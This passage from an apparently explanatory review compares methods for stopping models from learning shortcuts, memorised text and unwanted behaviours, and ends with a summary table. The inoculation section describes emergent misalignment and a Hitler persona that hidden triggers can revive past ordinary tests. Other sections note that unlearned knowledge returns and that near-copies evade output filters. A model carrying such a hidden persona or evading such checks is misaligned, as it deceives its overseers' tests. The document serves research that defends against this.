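*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) takes a more direct approach for formal reasoning by having another language model replace each event in a question, such as a husband setting an alarm, with a randomly chosen letter, both during fine-tuning and when the model is used. On tests of causal and logical reasoning, models with about 3 billion weights fine-tuned this way on only 100 examples outperformed larger models and models given ordinary fine-tuning. The method works only when the answer doesn't depend on what the words refer to, so it couldn't help a model decide whether France is larger than Brazil.

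### Inoculation prompting

Naming the wanted feature in a classifier's prompt can make the fine-tuned model rely more on that feature. Inoculation prompting instead adds an instruction naming the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and developers leave that instruction out when they deploy the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

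The likely explanation is similar to the calculation for the biased model. Once the instruction has made Spanish probable, a Spanish answer produces little loss, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. Tan and colleagues tested this idea with instructions that depended on an invented association, such as one between a person called Alice and writing in capitals. The instructions worked only after the model had learned the association.

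Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested inoculation prompting on a spurious correlation. In their training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings and all others had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions about an unrelated feature did much worse, so developers have to know the shortcut before they can write a useful instruction.

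Developers can choose an instruction by checking how strongly it produces the behaviour before fine-tuning. In four comparisons, the strength of the behaviour correlated with how well the instruction worked, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording can still matter. To stop a model from agreeing with wrong solutions, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

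Developers also use inoculation against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment in a production training run that rewarded successful behaviour. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Anthropic has begun to use inoculation in training Claude.

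A model trained with an inoculation prompt may still have the unwanted behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that learned to answer as Hitler from training data that included such a prompt. The persona returned when the researchers used that prompt, but also when they used "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", so an ordinary test would miss it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly revived a behaviour were those whose internal vectors were closest to the inoculation prompt's, which could help developers find such triggers.

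A prompt also can't inoculate against a behaviour that the model won't or can't produce on request. Riché and colleagues instead train an adapter to show only the unwanted trait. They attach it while training a second adapter on the real data, then discard the first. In one test, the training answers were in French and enciphered by shifting letters. Prompts failed because the model could not write the cipher on request, but with the adapters it learned French without reliably learning the cipher. The simplest version of the method also left fewer and weaker triggers than prompts did. Over nine experiments, the adapters gave the best trade-offs on average between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the results varied too much to say how large the advantage is.

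### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. If those layers already recognise the core feature, changing the last layer's weights may be enough to remove a shortcut. To test whether the earlier layers recognise it, Kirichenko and colleagues trained an image network on versions of Waterbirds and then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey.

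When 95% of training backgrounds matched the bird, accuracy on the worst group was 73.8% with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. When all of them matched, accuracy was 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on grey, so the networks trained on mostly or entirely matching backgrounds had learned to recognise birds almost as well but gave the background too much influence. Pretraining on other photographs may have helped, though the researchers found similar results without pretraining on other data.

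They corrected the weighting by freezing the rest of the network and training a new last layer on a small held-out set in which every group was equally common. This matched or beat methods that need more computation on standard tests, and it took only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large image networks. Reusing the original training examples worked less well. The method needs group labels for the held-out set, and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) explores ways to reduce the number required.

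These results limit how far gradient starvation can explain shortcuts. On images that joined a digit to a second object, a new last layer could often use the second object even when the digit always matched the label, provided the object wasn't much harder to recognise than the digit. The exception was photographs of cars and trucks, but a new last layer could use these too when 1% of the digits contradicted the label.

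*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that worst-group training also gains mostly from better weights in the last layer, rather than from better features. Qiu and colleagues observed that retraining reduced the weights on neurons for the spurious feature relative to those for the core feature. Despite the success of last-layer retraining on standard tests, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) that on medical data it could help the worst groups but left the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

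The method does not transfer easily to a general language model, whose last layer scores the whole vocabulary for every task. No small balanced dataset would cover all of those tasks.

### Editing weights tied to memorised text

Zeroing a small number of Pythia's weights stopped it from reciting 64 passages, but finding those weights required having the passages. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) look for weights that hold memorised text in general. They estimate how sharply the loss curves along different directions in the weights, averaged over a sample of text. A direction that stores one passage may matter a lot for that passage and very little for others. If its curvature is 100 on one text in 10,000 and zero on the rest, its average is 0.01. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 on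 every text, so its average would be 1. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove stored passages and preserve general skills.

The researchers edited three layers of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and recitation of famous quotations fell from the same level to 16.1%. A rival method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, reduced recitation to 6% for the training passages but only to 60% for the quotations, so it generalised less well to other kinds of text. The edit needs no list of passages, but the researchers used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

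The edit raised the average loss on other text by about 0.18. The model kept at least 95% of its former score on logic tests, but only 74–86% on factual questions without a source text and 66–74% on mathematics. In one example it set up a word problem correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% on questions about who runs a company, but barely changed on some common kinds of fact. The directions that store passages evidently also store useful exceptions and rarely used facts.

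Some newer methods leave most of the model's computation unchanged. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, correct the model's internal vectors only at tokens where a probe detects recitation. They find the relevant tokens by comparing the model with another that has had less exposure to the text. Their method suppressed memorised text about as well as strong alternatives and used 10 to 100 times less computation than methods that optimise the weights. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) adds a layer that compresses the final vectors before the model predicts a token, and *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removes redundant attention heads.

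Natural text is harder to remove from a model than the random strings that many experiments use. Ghosal and colleagues repeated both kinds 128 times in training and then deleted the neurons most responsible for memorizing them. Removing the random strings damaged the model less than removing ordinary stories did, probably because a model stores ordinary text partly in neurons it also uses for language in general.

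### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it loses particular text or knowledge. The simplest form raises the cross-entropy loss on the unwanted text while keeping it low on other text, so developers need examples of both. This loss has no upper limit, so raising it too far can damage the model's general abilities.

Later training can quickly bring the material back, which is a greater problem. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with RMU, a leading unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal vectors for the unwanted subject. They fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles, and counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it. A model trained without the biology articles needed 325 steps and the model with deleted biology weights needed 350, but the RMU model caught up within 50,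 so RMU had left much of the knowledge in place.

The material can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. Shilov and colleagues cite studies in which it returned after harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, or when users reworded their questions.

### Blocking exact copies at output

Developers can also leave the model as it is and check its output against a list of protected passages. A Bloom filter does this without storing the text. It is a long row of bits, all initially 0. For each protected passage, several formulas each pick a position, and the filter sets the bits at those positions to 1. A new passage matches if all of its positions hold a 1. The filter never misses an exact match, but it gives occasional false alarms. A filter covering every 50-token stretch of a million books, each 100,000 tokens long, would take up about 375 gigabytes at 30 bits per stretch. About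 one unprotected stretch in two million would set off a false alarm.

Hans and colleagues note that such filters miss near-duplicates. A copy with one changed token in every 50 passes, because no 50-token stretch of it matches the original. Spelling differences alone can be enough, even when no one is trying to evade the filter. The filter can also block legitimate quotations, such as the text of a statute. It doesn't change the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

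### What each method requires

Only the goldfish loss and differential privacy work without a description of what to suppress, and both target memorised text. To suppress a shortcut, developers must identify either the shortcut itself or some examples where it fails. Teaching a model to refuse when it is unsure would not require this, but that approach failed in the experiments with invented surnames.

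| Method | What developers must know | Result | Cost or weakness | Use on large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish loss | No particular passages | Articles memorised fell from 84 to 0 out of 100 | A third more text at k = 4 | Yes, up to 70 billion weights |
| Differential privacy | No particular passages | No memorisation detected in a million passages | 11% on TriviaQA, against 40% | One billion weights |
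| Memorisation sinks | Which passages are copies | Closed at least half of the loss gap | An ID for every passage | Up to 1.7 billion weights |
| Weights reserved for a subject | Labels for much of the subject's text | Relearning took 350 steps | About 5% more computation | Only 254 million weights |
| Worst-group loss | The group of every example | Can clearly beat ordinary training | Group labels | Mainly classifiers |
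| Upweighting a first model's errors | Some groups, to choose settings | Depends on when the first model stops | A second training run | Mainly classifiers |
| Biased model plus main model | The shortcut | Cancels the clue in the worked example | Lower accuracy on ordinary data | Mainly classifiers |
| Random letters for events | That the events' names are irrelevant | Beat larger models with 100 examples | Another model must rewrite each question | About 3 billion weights |
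| Inoculation prompting | The unwanted behaviour | 75–90% less emergent misalignment | Related prompts can revive it | Yes, in production |
| Last-layer retraining | Groups in a small data set | Matched or beat costlier methods | Minutes of computation | Mainly classifiers |
| Weight editing by curvature | Some memorised text, to choose layers | Recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% | Worse arithmetic and recall of rare facts | 7 billion weights |
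| Unlearning | The text or subject to remove | Undone within 50 steps of fine-tuning | Can damage general abilities | Yes |
| Output blocking | All the protected text | Stops exact copies | Near copies pass | Yes |
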